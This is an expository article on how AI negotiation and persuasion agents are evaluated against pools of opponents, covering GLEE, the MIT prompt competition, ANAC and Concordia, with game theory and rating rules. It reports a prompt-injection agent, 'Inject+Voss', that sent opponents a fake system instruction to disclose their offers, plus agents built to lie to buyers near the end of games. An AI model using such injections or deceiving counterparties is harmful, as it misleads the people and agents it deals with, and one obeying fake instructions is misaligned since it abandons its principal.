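# Evaluating AI negotiation and persuasion agents against shared pools of human and AI opponents

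## The three games and the shared pool of opponents

Dividing a sum of money, agreeing on a price and persuading a customer to buy are standard subjects of economics. Researchers now also use them to test AI agents, which are programs, often containing a large language model, that act on their own over many turns. The agent plays a long series of games against other agents and against people. Each game ends with a payoff, and the payoffs determine the agent's rank. A large recent example is the GLEE Competition of August 2026. Its games come from the benchmark Games in Language-based Economic Environments (GLEE). Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *GLEE*, along with records of more than 80,000 games between language models.

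Shapira and colleagues reproduce one full game in which two language models, named Alice and Bob, had ten rounds to divide $1,000. If they failed to agree, both would get nothing. Each round of delay reduced the money's value by 10% for Bob but not for Alice, and the instructions gave both players both rates. Alice opened by asking for $900, with a note that presented this as a fair start. Bob refused and, as the proposer in the second round, offered $500 each. Alice accepted. Alice's $500 kept its full value, while Bob's was worth $450 after the one-round delay.

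It is hard to tell from the payoffs alone whether Alice played well, because they also depend on Bob. Given the same opening move, a more timid Bob would have taken the $100, and a more stubborn one might have held out for $650 in the second round.

That dependence is a large part of why researchers use such games. A model can recall the answers to an ordinary test if it saw the questions during training. A bargaining game has no fixed answers to recall, because the right reply to an offer of $500 depends on what the other player will do after a refusal. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, contrast GLEE with question-answering benchmarks because its outcomes depend on adaptation, incentives and communication over several turns. The MindGames Organizer & Participation Teams (2026), in *MindGames*, similarly argue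 that written vignettes and single-game tests miss the sustained reasoning needed to deal with other agents.

The benchmark's records show that a model's earnings can depend heavily on its opponent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Bob in the money-dividing game, the model that earned most as Alice was Mistral Large, which ranked only eleventh of thirteen in that role overall. Although there are no fixed answers to memorise, an entrant can still prepare by learning the habits of the players in the pool. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, used 77,467 usable games from the public records to work out what players typically earn in each setting.

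GLEE has three game families, each with a well-known theoretical result. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) point out in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* that none of these results predicts how a mixed pool of agents and people will react to repeated pressure. These results are still the natural place to start, since most entrants built their agents around them.

### Bargaining

In bargaining, two players, Alice and Bob, divide a fixed sum. Alice proposes a split in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds, and the other player accepts or refuses. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after each round of delay. If they agree in round t, a player with share s and discount factor d receives the sum multiplied by s × d^(t − 1). If they never agree, both receive zero.

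The theory goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1982 analysed the version with no last round and with discount factors that both players know. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Rubinstein required more: the strategies must also be best replies from every position the game could reach, including positions that never come up. Exactly one outcome survives. The players agree in the first round, and the first proposer's share is

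(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

where d1 is the proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's.

 

The formula follows from two conditions. Let x be the share Alice keeps when Alice proposes, and y the share Bob keeps when Bob proposes. Alice must offer Bob exactly what Bob would get by waiting, so 1 − x = d2·y. In the same way, 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for x gives the formula. With both discount factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, about 53%, which is a small advantage. With 0.95 for the proposer and 0.8 for the responder, the proposer gets 0.2/0.24, about 83%, so greater patience adds much more to the share here than proposing first does.

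A known last round changes how the money is split. In the opening game, Bob makes the final offer in round 10 and can demand the whole $1,000, since Alice gets nothing if she refuses. In round 9, Alice must therefore offer Bob $900, which is worth as much to him as $1,000 a round later, and she keeps $100. In round 8, Bob must leave Alice that $100 and keeps $900. In round 7, the prospect of $900 a round later is worth only $810 to Bob, so Alice keeps $190. Working back to round 1 in the same way, Alice keeps about $410. With no last round, the same discount factors (1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob) would give Alice the whole $1,000.

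By the ten-round calculation, Bob could have kept about $656 in round 2, but he offered $500 instead. Alice finished $90 above the theoretical share because of Bob's generosity.

The formula also works badly for seven of the benchmark's sixteen pairs of discount factors. Each factor can be 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and if either is 1, the formula gives the proposer everything or nothing, or becomes zero divided by zero. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, avoided this by keeping the agent's shares between 30% and 70% in these games and in games without a stated end. Games without a stated end still have a hidden limit, which Srivastava and Aqlan put at round 99.

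In half of the settings, a player does not know the other's discount factor and has to guess it from the offers. The part of an agent that makes this guess is its opponent model. Arnold's opponent model keeps ten candidate discount factors, from 0.5 to 0.99, and after each offer gives more weight to the candidates that would have predicted it. To find out whether the guessing helped, Arnold ran an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of an agent to see how its results change. Arnold replaced the estimates with fixed values and played the same simulated games again.

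### Negotiation

In the negotiation game, Alice tries to sell Bob a product. Each values it at a different amount, and they take turns proposing a price. If they trade, Alice earns the price minus her valuation, and Bob earns his valuation minus the price. If they do not trade, both earn zero. Taking longer to agree does not reduce either player's earnings.

A player's reservation value is the worst price that player can accept without ending up worse off. Here it equals the player's valuation of the product. Under the instructions, for example, a seller with an $8,000 product can stop at any moment and sell it to a third person, John, for $8,000. The zone of agreement is the range of prices that leaves both sides better off than no deal. If the seller values the product at $80 and the buyer values it at $120, any price between the two works, and they share a $40 gain. A price of $100 splits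 the gain evenly, while $115 gives the seller $35 and the buyer $5.

The buyer and seller each value the product at 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times a base amount, which gives sixteen possible pairs of valuations. The buyer's valuation is higher in six pairs, the seller's is higher in six, and the two are equal in four. So in ten of the sixteen pairs, no price benefits both sides. A payoff of zero can therefore be the result of perfect play, and an agent that closes every deal sometimes does so at a loss.

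Where a zone exists, theory predicts its edges better than the price inside it. If both values are public and there is a single round, the seller can ask for the buyer's full valuation and take the entire gain. With ten rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and has the advantage. When the buyer's value is hidden but the seller has a prior belief about it, the seller names one fixed price and does not haggle, according to a classical result that Shapira and colleagues cite. A hidden valuation is easier to guess in the game than in a real market because the grid allows only four multiples, and Srivastava and Aqlan built their agent's estimates around that limit.

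### Persuasion

The persuasion game runs for twenty rounds at a fixed price. In each round, the seller sees whether the product is high or low quality and sends the buyer a message, then the buyer decides whether to buy. The seller earns the same from every sale, whatever the quality. The buyer gains from a high-quality product and loses the price on a low-quality one, which is worth nothing.

Suppose the seller recommends every high-quality product and also a fraction q of the low-quality ones. A rational buyer who knows q will follow the recommendation as long as the average recommended product is worth its price. The highest rate of false recommendation that such a buyer tolerates is

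q* = min(1, p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1))

where p is the chance of high quality, v the value of a high-quality product and c the price. For p = 0.5, v = 1.25 and c = 1, q* is 0.25. Out of 200 products, 100 are good, and the seller recommends those and 25 of the bad ones. The buyer pays 125 for the lot and receives 100 products worth 1.25 each, which is also 125. One more false recommendation and the buyer would do better to stop buying.

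The calculation assumes that the seller can commit to a policy in advance and that the buyer knows the policy, a setting economists call Bayesian persuasion. Without commitment, a seller facing a single round would send whichever message sells best, whether the product is good or bad, so the buyer would learn nothing from the message and ignore it. In the example, the average product is worth 0.625 and costs 1, so the buyer would never buy, and the seller would lose the 125 sales it makes with commitment.

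GLEE sellers cannot commit, but the game is repeated, and the buyer learns the quality after each round and can stop trusting a seller who lied. Shapira and colleagues note that reputation can partly substitute for commitment when a new buyer arrives each round, while a single long-lived buyer usually makes several equilibria possible, so there is no single prediction. Reputation also matters less as the last round approaches. Srivastava and Aqlan designed their seller to start lying once too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it.

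The room for deception varies widely across the benchmark's fifteen combinations of three values of p and five values of v. In nine of them, q* reaches 1, which means a buyer who ignored the seller and bought everything would at least break even on average. A seller who recommends everything therefore does not harm the buyer on average in these nine combinations, so a high sales figure is not evidence of harmful deception there, as it might be in the other six.

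### The grid of configurations

A configuration is one full setting of a game's parameters. Shapira and colleagues chose a few values for each parameter and took every combination, which gives 1,320 configurations.

| | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic values | Each player's discount factor: 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 | Each player's valuation: 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times the base amount | Chance of high quality: 1/3, 0.5 or 0.8; value of high quality: 1.2, 1.25, 2, 3 or 4 times the price |
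| Money scale | 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 | 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 | 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 |
| Rounds | 12, or many and unknown | 1, 10, or many and unknown | 20 |
| Information | Players know each other's discount factor, or do not | Players know each other's valuation, or do not | Seller knows the buyer's value for high quality, or does not |
| Messages | Bare offers, or offers with free text | Bare offers, or offers with free text | Yes/no signal, or free text |
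| Buyer | – | – | One lasting buyer, or a new buyer each round |
| Configurations | 384 | 576 | 360 |

Two of these rows would make no difference to perfectly rational players in the textbook models, because the money scale drops out of the bargaining formula and free text doesn't change the payoffs. Shapira and colleagues included both because real players, human or machine, may respond to them. For example, a 40–60 split can seem generous or greedy depending on the reason given for it.

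An agent's role (first or second proposer, seller or buyer) matters as much as the configuration. In a twelve-round bargaining game with both discount factors at 0.9, backward induction gives the first proposer about 38% of the sum and the second about 62%, because the second proposer makes the final offer. Earning 45% is therefore a good result for the first proposer but a bad one for the second. The competition therefore ranks each payoff only against payoffs from the same configuration and role, with a correction for the opponent's strength.

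### The GLEE Competition

The GLEE Competition turned the benchmark into a live event. According to the call for participation, it ran from 1 to 29 August 2026, offered US$6,000 in prizes, and let people either enter a program or play through a web page. The host is a workshop on interpreting agent behaviour at NeurIPS, a large yearly machine-learning conference. Entrants could also submit four-page papers about their agents, and much of what outsiders know about the event comes from those papers.

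The server draws the configuration, and a player has 120 seconds for each turn. A bargaining player can accept an offer, refuse it, or walk away. Walking away leaves both sides with zero. The competition draws every entrant's opponents from a shared pool, which Srivastava and Aqlan describe as a mixture of humans, language-model agents, and the organisers' baselines. The GLEE Competition leaderboard lists the organisers' models for reference, but they hold no rank and win no prizes. Arnold reports that the platform disclosed the opponent's identity in roughly half of games.

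An entry does not have to include a language model. The rules allow hand-written strategies and changes to the code during the event, but they don't allow programs to play in the separate track for humans. Fu, Qi and colleagues, who took first place, used a language model to revise their agent between games, but ordinary code made nearly all of the final decisions during play (*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, 2026). Srivastava and Aqlan's agent made no language-model calls while playing.

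Estimates of the field's size range from 71 to 488 because entrants counted different things. Srivastava and Aqlan give 71 ranked accounts, Arnold 198 teams, and Galat and Rizoiu 488 agents in the bargaining game at the close. One account could run several agents, and the leaderboard ranked it by its best one. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 298,357 games collected with five agents in fifteen days, and Srivastava and Aqlan's four agents played about 349,000 between them. Each of those games also gave somebody else an opponent, so a few research teams supplied a good deal of the competition that other entrants faced.

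## Choosing who plays whom

An agent's average payoff depends on how well it does against each kind of opponent and how often it meets each kind. The evaluation's designers largely set these frequencies when they choose the pool, so their choice can determine which agent ranks first.

This is easy to check in a game much simpler than GLEE's. Two players each demand a share of 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Three agents always make the same demand, with Firm asking for 70, Fair for 50 and Soft for 30.

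| | Against Firm | Against Fair | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm earns | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fair earns | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Soft earns | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Now let each agent play many games against three different pools.

| Pool | Firm's average | Fair's average | Soft's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% Soft, 20% Fair | **56** | 50 | 30 |
| 50% Soft, 50% Fair | 35 | **50** | 30 |
| 80% Firm, 20% Soft | 14 | 10 | **30** |

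Each agent wins in one pool, although the agents themselves are the same in every pool. Firm earns 70 times the share of Soft players in the pool, Fair earns 50 times the share of players who aren't Firm, and Soft always earns 30. In a pool with no Firm players, Firm therefore earns more than Fair when more than five-sevenths of the players (about 71%) are Soft.

Even a small change in format can reverse the ranking. If the three agents play a round robin, in which each agent plays every other, Firm averages 35, Soft 30 and Fair 25. If each agent also plays a copy of itself, Fair averages 33, Soft 30 and Firm 23.

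In symbols, agent i's average payoff is

score(i) = Σ w(j) × u(i, j)

where u(i, j) is what agent i earns on average against opponent j, and w(j) is the share of games against j. A pool design is a way of setting the weights w. Five designs are common.

| Pool | What the average estimates | Who controls the mix | Can others repeat it? | How entrants can tune to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one agent | How well the agent deals with its own kind | The evaluator | Yes, with the agent's code | Make the agent accept its own usual offers |
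| Round robin among entrants | Payoff against one field, with every entrant counted equally | Whoever enters | Yes, if the organisers keep all the code | Guess the field, or learn it in practice rounds |
| Fixed reference opponents | Payoff against a known and perhaps dated set | The evaluator | Yes | Practise against the same opponents without limit |
| Held-out opponents | Payoff against strangers of a kind the evaluator chose | The evaluator, in secret | Yes, but they surprise entrants only once | Infer what is coming from the practice examples and the scoring rule |
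| Open live pool | Payoff against whoever was playing at the time | Everyone who plays | No | Adapt while the event is running |

Where opponents run on a commercial language model, repeating any of these also requires the provider to keep offering the same version of it.

### Copies of one agent

Self-play, in which an agent meets only copies of itself, needs no other entrants. It can show whether the agent reaches deals with its copy and how much value the pair wastes. Two Fair players share the whole 100, two Soft players leave 40 unclaimed, and two Firm players get nothing. Self-play can't show which of two different agents would score higher against the other, and a designer can pass the test with an agent that always offers and accepts an even split.

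In all three game families, Shapira and colleagues found no difference in efficiency or fairness between pairs running the same model and mixed pairs. Their records therefore do not support the idea that two copies of a language model understand each other unusually well.

### Round robins

The same records come from a near round robin, in which thirteen models filled both roles in all 169 possible pairings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been superseded. Each played 2,500 bargaining games, 2,500 negotiation games and 1,000 persuasion games as Alice, and the same number of each as Bob. No model was best against all partners, whether measured by its own earnings, efficiency or fairness.

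A model's earnings depended on its role as well as its partner. In bargaining, OpenAI's o3-mini was clearly the worst of the thirteen models as the first proposer, but third best as the second proposer. The other twelve models' estimated effects on earnings as first proposers ranged from −1.4 to 1.4, most with a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, so much of their ranking could be chance.

Shapira and colleagues also treated the choice of model as a game in which two users each pick a model to play for them, knowing the game family but not the configuration. In bargaining, the only equilibrium pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Alice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Bob. Negotiation had two equilibrium pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash selling to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B selling to Grok 2. Even within this small set, therefore, no single model is the best choice for every game and role.

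A large advantage of a round robin is that readers can apply their own weights to the results, if the organisers publish every pairing as well as the averages. A company that expects to face mostly one supplier's model can look up the results against that model and ignore the rest.

#### The MIT competition

The largest round robin between prompted agents took place online in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents designed by 278 participants from more than 40 countries. Participants wrote only prompts, the instructions that a language model follows. All the agents ran on the same model, so they differed only in their instructions.

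Participants first practised in a sandbox by negotiating the sale of a used lamp. The researchers then tested the prompts on an unannounced scenario, the sale of a used table. After feedback and five more days of practice, the final round had three scenarios. A buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, a landlord and a tenant settled a rental contract, and a recruiter and a job candidate agreed terms of employment. Only the price was at stake in the chair sale. The two contracts had several issues, so both parties could gain by trading concessions on different issues. Every agent met every other agent twice in the scenarios.

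The researchers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much value the pair created together, what impression the agent left on its counterpart, and how many turns the negotiation took. The AI counterparts provided the impression ratings. In a validation study, such ratings correlated moderately with human ones (0.576).

GPT-4.5 then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points, created more value and left better impressions. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warmer agents earned more overall because they reached deals more often.

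In a hypothetical pool, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations at 45 points each averages 40.5, and a hard one that closes 60% at 60 points averages 36. If the hard agent moved to a pool where opponents seldom walk away and closed 80%, it would average 48 and lead. So the result for warmth depends on how readily this pool's members walked away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. Participants also chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better prompts in other ways, so the correlation may not be due to warmth alone.

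An individual agent's results also depend on its opponents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent named "The Art of the Deal" that was prompted to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled even to claim value. "Inject+Voss" did much better by sending its counterpart a fake system instruction to list its opening, better and final offers, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. This trick, called prompt injection, works only while the pool contains agents that obey it.

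Inject+Voss, which tricked its opponents, ranked first for claiming value but in the bottom 4% for the impression it left, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. It would have won the competition if the organisers had ranked agents only by value claimed. The overall winner was NegoMate, which reasoned through its goals and limits in hidden notes before making offers. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression.

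#### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010, long before language models could negotiate, and has run every year since. Entrants submit programs that act as the negotiating agents. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes a format in which agents meet in round robins, with a fixed protocol and deadline, and bargain over packages of several issues. Each agent knows its own preferences, which don't change, but not its opponent's. The traditional score was average individual utility, the average value of the deals to the agent itself, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

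The 2022 league is a real case of the Firm, Fair and Soft example. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that finished second with an average of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. Another entrant, LuckyAgent2022, had a bug that stopped it from reaching agreement in most of its negotiations. Its creators fixed the bug, and when the organisers reran the tournament unofficially, the fix moved ChargingBoul into first place with 0.742. The makers of another negotiator, ANOTO, later tested ChargingBoul against a selection of strong agents, and it came tenth with 0.62.

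ChargingBoul also took advantage of the tournament format by making no late concessions to opponents it classed as hardliners. Shymanski reasoned that a hardliner succeeds only by exploiting agents that give way, so a failed deal hurts the hardliner's tournament average more than ChargingBoul's. This makes sense when the aim is to finish above the other entrants, but it wouldn't help a firm that wants the best available deal from one stubborn supplier.

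Each agent in a tournament is also an opponent for the others. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports an agent that won an ANAC-style tournament. The researchers then reran the whole tournament without it because its presence had affected the other agents' results. The tournament also included a scripted hardliner that resembled Firm. The hardliner reached agreement in 49.6% of its sessions and had an average utility of 0.496, so it got almost everything it wanted whenever it reached a deal.

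ANAC's organisers have changed the task repeatedly. In the 2025 edition, agents negotiated a sequence of linked deals, and there was a pilot with human negotiators, according to *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026). In 2026, one league began to reward agents for misleading their opponents. ANAC's rules, in *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), give the example of two people dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. Anna pretends bananas are her favourite too, then "gives them up" in return for the apples and cherries. Bart thinks he has won a concession, but Anna has her two favourite fruits.

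An agent's score in a negotiation has two parts:

score(A) = (u − r) / (u_max − r) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first part is agent A's gain from the deal, where u is the outcome's value to A, r is the value to A of no deal, and u_max is the value to A of its best possible outcome. The second part divides one extra point between the two agents according to how accurately each estimates the other's preferences. τ measures from 0 to 1 how well the estimated ranking of outcomes matches the true one. If A's estimate scores 0.8 and B's scores 0.4, A receives two-thirds of the point. An agent therefore gains by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately and by making its own hard to estimate.

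Under this rule, an agent's score also depends on how well the other agents in the pool model their opponents. An agent that produces no estimate has a τ of zero, so an opponent with any usable estimate takes the whole point. An agent with a usable estimate therefore wins that point easily in a pool where most agents have no opponent model, and its score will fall as agents with better models join.

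The league's leaderboard changed a great deal as more agents entered. On 20 March 2026, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) listed three simple agents, with DefaultAgent first on 5,155 points. On the closing board in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), an entry named Default Agent was last with 1,245, and the leader had 5,154. The larger pool may not explain the whole fall, because the number of scenarios had also risen from five to eight and the code may have changed. Still, first place against two other simple agents was a poor guide to the final ranking.

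ANAC ran regular tournaments through the season and invited people to keep uploading new versions until the deadline, so entrants had many chances to tune their agents. One agent appears on the closing board as MirageV144 and in the list for the official competition as MirageV145. The official pool also differed from the earlier ones, since only 32 of the 40 registered agents, counting the default one, qualified to play. Snake, third on the closing board, was missing from the official list after breaking a naming rule.

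### Fixed reference opponents

ANAC publishes its entrants' code, so researchers can build a pool that stays the same across evaluations. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) used 63 agents from the 2015 to 2018 competitions as opponents. The researchers compared their own agent with 15 top performers from this set by running each of the 16 against the full set, which included both weak and strong agents.

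Because the opponents in a pool like this don't change, a change in the score comes from the agent or from chance. But the score may be a poor guide to how the agent would do against opponents outside the pool. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a negotiator, trained by trial and error, that did well against a set of simple baseline agents. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the ANAC 2022 entrants added to the opponents, performance fell sharply against all opponents, even baselines that the earlier version had beaten. They suggest that the agent probably had little ability to learn what kind of opponent it was facing, so it relied on a single way of playing that was enough for the small pool but not the large one.

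A fixed pool also becomes outdated. Opponents from 2018 contain no language models, so an agent could top the list without ever facing persuasive text or a prompt injection. And because the code is public, an entrant can play the same 63 opponents as often as it likes and keep whatever happens to work against them.

### Held-out opponents

Organisers usually counter such tuning by keeping some opponents secret. The Concordia Contest, held in 2024 in connection with the NeurIPS conference, did this for agents that must both cooperate and look after their own interests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five simulated settings, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising collective action by workers. In the development phase, participants could test their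 agents on public scenarios and see the results. In the evaluation phase, the organisers ran the agents in scenarios that participants had not seen. Participants submitted only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

The organisers also controlled the mix of players inside each game. In "resident" mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and a few background players joined them. In "visitor" mode, a submitted agent joined a majority of background players. The same agent can score very differently in the two modes. Firm, for example, would earn close to 70 a game as a lone visitor among Soft players, but very little in a game made up mostly of Firms. Concordia scored cooperation, so its games tested whether a group's cooperation survived a few uncooperative members and whether a newcomer could pick up the habits of a cooperative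 group.

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents on the unseen scenarios, then had the top five play a round robin to decide the winner. Each finalist's result therefore depended on which other four agents had qualified. They found that some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but that agents struggled in scenarios that required persuasion or enforcing a norm.

Held-out opponents are unfamiliar to the entrants, but they still reflect the evaluator's judgement. Concordia's background players followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. The organisers also told participants in advance that every scenario would offer chances to cooperate. An agent could prepare for that without knowing the scenarios, and real markets don't guarantee such chances. Scenarios also stop being secret once they appear in a published analysis, so later entrants can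 practise on them.

The MIT researchers similarly held out scenarios, moving from negotiations over a lamp to a table and later to a job contract. But each agent's opponents were the other participants' agents, and the researchers had much less control over the mix of opponents than in Concordia.

### Open live pools

In the GLEE Competition, nobody controlled the mix of opponents. People joined when they liked, changed their code during the event and played as many games as their computers could run. Such a pool contains opponents that no evaluator would think of writing, and an agent that stops adapting does worse in it, but an evaluation can't be repeated against the same pool.

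Galat and Rizoiu's main agent, Milton, ranked 11th of 460 agents in bargaining on 28 August. Its rating rose to 2,431 on 29 August, which put it in fourth place, then fell by nearly 400 points within a day. It finished 96th of 488. Milton's bargaining policy was the same throughout, and both before and after the 29th it reached agreement in 99% of games and took about 49% of the money. The ratings of four other agents run by the team rose and fell with Milton's. Galat and Rizoiu describe a rating in this competition as "a rank within that hour's pool". It compares an agent's payoffs with other players', so it can change even when the agent's own results don't.

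Individual opponents changed their behaviour too. Galat and Rizoiu made near-equal offers to the same named opponents over 18 hours, and the acceptance rate fell from 45% to 33%. Their best forecasts came from a model that halved the weight of an observation every four hours, so evidence from the previous day had about one sixty-fourth of its original weight. These changes are a serious problem for comparing two versions of an agent by running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

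Softmax's *Negotiation Games* is a smaller live league with tighter rules. Each episode has three players, who meet in six one-on-one matches over a pile of books, hats and balls. The pile is worth ten points to each player, but players value the items differently and can't see each other's values. The server redraws the pairing, the items and the values for every match. Each policy is a prompt for Claude, and two scripted agents, one conceding and one stubborn, can also fill seats. The ranking listed only seven entrants, so a newcomer would still mostly learn to beat a handful of prompts.

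### Pairing, identity and repeated meetings

Even with a fixed set of players, the rule that pairs them can change how they behave. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested this with language models that set prices over many rounds and could look back at their own history. On a scale where a value close to 1 means that rivals price like a joint monopoly, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.481 when it kept the same rival and 0.039 when it got a new rival every round. In all eight repetitions, the score was higher when the rival stayed the same.

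Part of the difference came from confusion about who had done what. When the researchers showed each re-paired agent only its past rounds against its current rival, the average rose to 0.249, closing a little under half of the gap. A second model, Mistral 7B, priced at about 0.97 under both pairing rules, so close to the monopoly level that a lasting partner had no room to raise its prices. An evaluation that shuffles opponents may therefore miss behaviour that would appear between two firms whose agents deal with each other every day, and how much it misses depends on the model.

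Repeated meetings help an agent only if it can remember them. In ANAC's 2022 league, each pair met for 50 timed rounds, and Shymanski's agent, ChargingBoul, adjusted its bidding in each round based on the opponent's behavior in the previous one. ANAC's 2026 rules keep the repeated meetings but forbid agents to store anything between them. A high score in 2022 could therefore reflect what an agent had learned about a particular opponent across rounds, while under the 2026 rules an agent can learn only within a single negotiation.

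GLEE falls in between, because agents could keep records on the opponents that the platform named. Arnold found these records of little use because the agent typically met an opponent only once or twice. Srivastava and Aqlan kept an "opponent book" that came into use after 25 games against the same name. The two accounts probably differ because knowing opponents' names is much more useful to a team that plays many more games. Arnold's agent had played 1,130 persuasion games, 2,343 bargaining games and 5,418 negotiation games when its ratings peaked, while Srivastava and Aqlan's main agent played more than 117,000 games in all.

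Knowing whether an opponent is human or AI can affect how an agent plays, even at a first meeting. Srivastava and Aqlan set their bargaining agent to offer at least 37% of the money to an opponent disclosed as human, 26% to one disclosed as an AI agent, and 32% to one whose type was unknown. If the platform had hidden every opponent's type, the evaluation would have measured only how the agent bargained with the 32% minimum.

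### Several agents per account

GLEE ranks each account by its best agent. This favours teams that enter more copies of an agent, because luck and timing give identical agents different ratings. Srivastava and Aqlan finished with four agents running the same final policy, rated 2,033, 2,056, 2,093 and 2,098. The highest rating put their account in 26th place, and it was 28 points above the average of the four and 42 above their main agent's rating.

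The spread was wider within one game family. Two of the copies always used identical bargaining rules, even during a 45-hour experiment that changed other parts of their play, but their bargaining ratings ended at 1,987 and 2,231. A 244-point gap between two entries on that leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one bargains better than the other.

Extra copies of an agent also change the other agents' scores. In the round robin without self-play at the start of this section, Firm won with 35 to Soft's 30 and Fair's 25. If Firm's designer enters a second Firm, each Firm drops to 23, Fair drops to 17 and Soft wins. Adding a second Soft instead raises Firm to 47. ANAC limits this kind of influence by barring participants from co-authoring more than three agents and requiring that each agent be developed independently.

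## Turning payoffs into ratings

A payoff of 40 can be excellent or poor. Suppose a seller values a product at 80 and sells it for 120. If the buyer also values it at 120, the seller has taken the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer values it at 150, the total gain is 70, and the seller has taken a little over half. For a player dividing $10,000 in a bargaining game, $40 is close to nothing. To rank agents that played different games, organisers have to put these payoffs on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which style of play ranks highest.

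### GLEE's rating rule

The GLEE Competition turns payoffs into ratings in four steps. According to Fu and colleagues, the platform first ranks each payoff within its configuration and role and corrects the rank for the opponent's strength, using the opponent's own rating. This gives the adjusted percentile z, a number from 0 to 1.

Next, the platform turns z into a rating for that one game, using a formula that Galat and Rizoiu give as

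G = 2000 + 8000 × (z − 0.5)

A z of 0.5 gives 2,000 and a z of 0.6 gives 2,800. A single game can score anywhere from −2,000 to 6,000, so the platform lets each game move the agent's running rating R only a small step η towards G:

new R = R + η × (G − R)

With a step of 1%, a game rated 2,800 moves a running rating from 2,000 to 2,008. Galat and Rizoiu report that the step never falls below 0.2%. At that minimum, the same game would add 1.6 points.

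Finally, the leaderboard shows a version of R pulled towards the entry value of 1,000. After g games the displayed rating is

D = 1000 + (R − 1000) × g/(g + 30)

An underlying rating of 2,200 displays as 1,600 after 30 games, about 2,091 after 300 and about 2,188 after 3,000. This keeps a newcomer with a few lucky games away from the top, but it also lets an agent that has played more games rank above a better one. An agent with an underlying rating of 2,150 and 3,000 games displays as 2,139, ahead of the 2,200 agent with 300 games.

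The displayed rating of Arnold's bargaining agent peaked at 1,996.4 after 2,343 games, just under the 2,000 that Arnold describes as the field median. Undoing the pull gives a rating of about 2,009, just above that median.

Each agent has a separate rating in each game family, and its overall rating is the average of the three. Fu and colleagues' winning agent finished with 2,760 in bargaining, 2,762 in negotiation and 2,262 in persuasion, which average about 2,595. In the rating formula, 80 points equal one percentage point of rank, and the agent's three ratings correspond to adjusted percentiles of about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53. The competition's winner therefore typically placed only modestly above the middle of its comparison group.

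### What the rule rewards

Suppose the platform has collected 100 payoffs for the first proposer in a bargaining configuration with $100 to divide. The table below leaves out the correction for the opponent and counts a tie as half a win, as Srivastava and Aqlan did when they scored games themselves.

| Payoff | Players who got it | Percentile | Game rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 0.10 | −1,200 |
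| $40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $50 | 50 | 0.55 | 2,400 |
| $55 | 10 | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| $60 | 10 | 0.95 | 5,600 |

An agent that raises its payoff from $50 to $55 gains 2,400 points, because it passes the fifty players who settled for an even split. Raising it another $5 gains only 800 points.

Rating agents by average percentile instead of average earnings changes how much risk they should take. Suppose an agent can take a certain $50, or demand $55 and get nothing if the other side refuses. The demand raises its average earnings only if it succeeds more than about 91% of the time. If $50 is at the 55th percentile, $55 at the 85th and $0 at the 10th, the demand raises its average percentile if it succeeds more than 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55. In this example, an agent tuned for the leaderboard would therefore take gambles that lower its average earnings.

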